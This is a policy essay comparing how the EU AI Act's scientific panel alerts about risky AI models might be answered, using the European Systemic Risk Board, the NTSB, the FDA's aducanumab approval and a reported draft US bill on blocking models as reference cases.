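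When the Commission consulted on a draft in 2024, the Future of Life Institute proposed that the secretariat publish anonymised alerts and that the AI Office publish a summary of every decision to act or not, with trade secrets protected. It pointed out that many businesses build products on these models and need time to plan. Neither proposal is in the final text.

There is a reasonable case for keeping alerts secret. An alert may rest on a suspicion with a one-in-three chance of being right, and publishing it could drive away a developer's customers before anyone has tested the model. It might also describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. Panel members may write more frankly in private. The July regulation protects this frankness by excluding the panel's internal documents from the file that an accused developer can inspect, although the Commission can still use what it needs to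 prove an infringement.

These are mostly reasons to delay publication. Security researchers who find a flaw in software face the same problem, and many give the maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair it before they publish. The AI Office could likewise give the panel its full reasons at once and publish a summary some months later, or wait longer if the danger remained. None of the arguments for secrecy justifies keeping the reasons from the panel, whose members have all signed declarations of confidentiality.

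### Two systems that require an answer

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for dangers to the EU's financial system, such as a housing bubble. It can't regulate banks, so it sends warnings and recommendations to governments and authorities that can. Recipients of a recommendation, though not of a warning, must report what they have done or justify doing nothing, a rule known as "act or explain". The board then grades each response.

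In 2016 the board sent warnings about housing markets to eight countries. Some of them then tightened their mortgage rules, but the board judged that seven of the eight had still not done enough. It sent recommendations to six of those seven in 2019, and in 2021 it decided to send one to the seventh, Austria. The United Kingdom, which had left the EU by then, never received one. The warnings carried no duty to respond, and an EU alert about an AI model is legally closer to these warnings than to a recommendation.

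The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent the next one, but it cannot impose them. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, whose department includes the aviation regulator, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing. The reply must say whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, and give a timetable for adopting it or detailed reasons for refusing. The law requires the recommendation and the reply to be public.

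| | EU alert about an AI model | Systemic Risk Board recommendation | Transportation Safety Board recommendation to the secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Two weeks, which can restart | Set in each recommendation | 90 days |
| Reasons for refusing | No stated duty | Required | Required |
| Publication | No stated duty | The board decides case by case | Required |
| Who judges the response | AI Office | The board | The board |

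The safety board has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients have acted favourably on over 80% of them. That figure has the same weakness as the FDA's 88% agreement with its committees, since a board can raise it by asking for things that recipients already plan to do. It also doesn't measure how quickly recipients act. In July 1996, a fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people. That December, the board recommended designing airliners to keep explosive vapour out of their tanks. The aviation regulator issued a rule requiring this for many airliners in July 2008, more than 11 years later. A deadline for replying therefore doesn't ensure prompt action, and few AI models stay on the market for even a quarter of that time.

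Both boards decide for themselves whether a response is good enough (last row of the table), and this is probably the most useful feature for an AI panel to adopt. The safety board can mark a reply unacceptable and leave the recommendation open for years, so a regulator can't end the matter by filing the recommendation away. The AI panel could do the same without any change in the law by keeping its own register, in which an alert stays open until the members accept the office's response.

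A panel of 60 part-time scientists would find this harder than the safety board does with its several hundred staff. Both boards also tell the recipient what to do, so it is possible to check whether the recipient has done it. The panel has another reason to include the action it wants, because an alert that only describes a danger gives the office nothing definite to accept or refuse.

### The aducanumab case

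The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a good test of whether a duty to explain would help, because almost everyone agrees that the agency handled its advisers badly.

Biogen, the drug's maker, stopped both of its large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later that year it analysed a larger set of data and announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

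The FDA took the drug to its committee on 6 November 2020. The company and the agency's reviewers produced a joint briefing document instead of the usual separate ones, although the FDA's statistician attached a dissent. The committee voted 10 to 0, with one member uncertain, against relying on the favourable trial. But on another question, five members agreed that there was strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying biology of the disease, and six were uncertain. However, an FDA official told them that the agency was not using the drug's effect on amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains, as a substitute for evidence of benefit.

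On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval on exactly that basis and gave Biogen about nine years to confirm that patients benefited. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

Three committee members resigned within days of the approval. Joel Perlmutter had voted against the drug. David Knopman had sat out the meeting because he had worked on one of the trials. Aaron Kesselheim called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues on how often the FDA follows its committees. The study describes the episode as a lesson in the reputational harm of overruling advisers without adequate justification.

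In July the FDA's acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, asked the health department's inspector general to look into the agency's contacts with Biogen. Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated separately and reported in December 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. In January 2025 the inspector general reported on 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including this one.

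In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of Biogen's drug aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, so very few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether the drug worked. Biogen said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness.

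### What a duty to explain would have changed

Requiring the FDA to explain its decision afterwards would have changed very little. US drug law already required it to document its rationale after hearing from a committee. The agency also published an explanation on the day of the approval and released internal memos later that month.

The timing was the problem. If the FDA had been obliged to answer the committee before deciding, it would have had to put the amyloid argument to people who could respond. They would surely have pointed out that the drug also cleared amyloid in the trial where patients didn't benefit. They might also have caught a plainer mistake in the first label, which allowed the drug for anyone with Alzheimer's though the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA had to narrow the label a month later.

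The FDA might still have approved the drug. Its argument also looks stronger now than it did in 2021, because two later drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in large trials. Exchanging reasons with the committee might not have shown that the committee was right, but it would have made the FDA's decision more defensible.

For the EU panel, the equivalent would be a draft closure. Before closing an alert, the office would send the panel its reasons and wait a week for a reply. The office would still make the final decision, and the extra week is short compared with the delays that Article 19 already permits.

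EU panellists need this more than FDA advisers do. The FDA committee's meeting, vote and documents were public, so Medicare, journalists and Congress could see what the agency had overruled, and members who resigned could explain why. An EU panellist who resigned over a closed alert could say that they disagreed with the office, but their declaration of confidentiality would probably prevent them from revealing which model they were worried about or what the evidence was.

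### The burden of proof for stopping a model

Even an office that takes an alert seriously may not be able to stop the model. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would allow blocking a model only when there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

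The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examined the model. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

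An alert from the EU panel would have no standing in an American court, but comparing one with this test shows how demanding it is. The draft alert about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rested on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, was stronger than most alerts are likely to be:

| What the court would need | What the draft alert offers |
|---|---|
| One of the three causes | Yes, a cyberattack |
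| Foreseeable risk | Probably, since the models succeeded in every completed run |
| Imminent risk | No, because it doesn't estimate how often attackers could get past the safeguards |
| More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people | No estimate |
| Harm from blocking the model | Nothing |

The alert would fail to show that the harm was imminent or large enough. More research would help establish the size, but imminence is harder to show. The department would probably need evidence that somebody was about to use the model for an attack, or that the model was already out of control, and by then a court case might take too long. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met these requirements either. It had already happened, but there was no sign of damage on the required scale, and OpenAI had switched off the main model involved by the time an outsider could have gone to court.

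The draft bill contains something like an alert. Evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That clause wouldn't require them to report a danger that was serious but not yet imminent, even though a warning is most useful at that stage. Under review "without deference", a judge could still consider the evaluators' report, but the department would have to prove the danger afresh rather than rely on their authority.

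Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies", and after the criticism it promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. There is a good case for involving a court, because blocking a model can disrupt millions of users and ruin a company, and a government might use the power against a developer it dislikes. Hashim, though very critical of the bill, thinks it is clearly the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. A judge is a good protection against such targeting, but the bill could keep the judge and drop the word "imminent".

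No alert should have to meet a test like this one, because the purpose of an alert is to start an inquiry. The EU's rules are better in this respect because they require less evidence at the start. The panel needs only a reason to suspect danger, and the Commission must then find "serious and substantiated concern" through its own tests before it requests safeguards. In an emergency there may be no time to test. The Commission could still request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model, since that step need only be "necessary and appropriate". But it can order urgent interim measures only if there is an apparent breach of the Act, so a developer that had followed the rules could argue that this power didn't apply, however dangerous its model was.

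The FDA can halt a clinical trial by telephone if the trial appears to expose patients to an unreasonable and significant risk, and then has up to 30 days to explain why in writing. An AI regulator could have a similar power to suspend a model for a few weeks after an alert, provided its own staff agreed the danger was urgent and a court could lift the suspension if the written reasons were poor.
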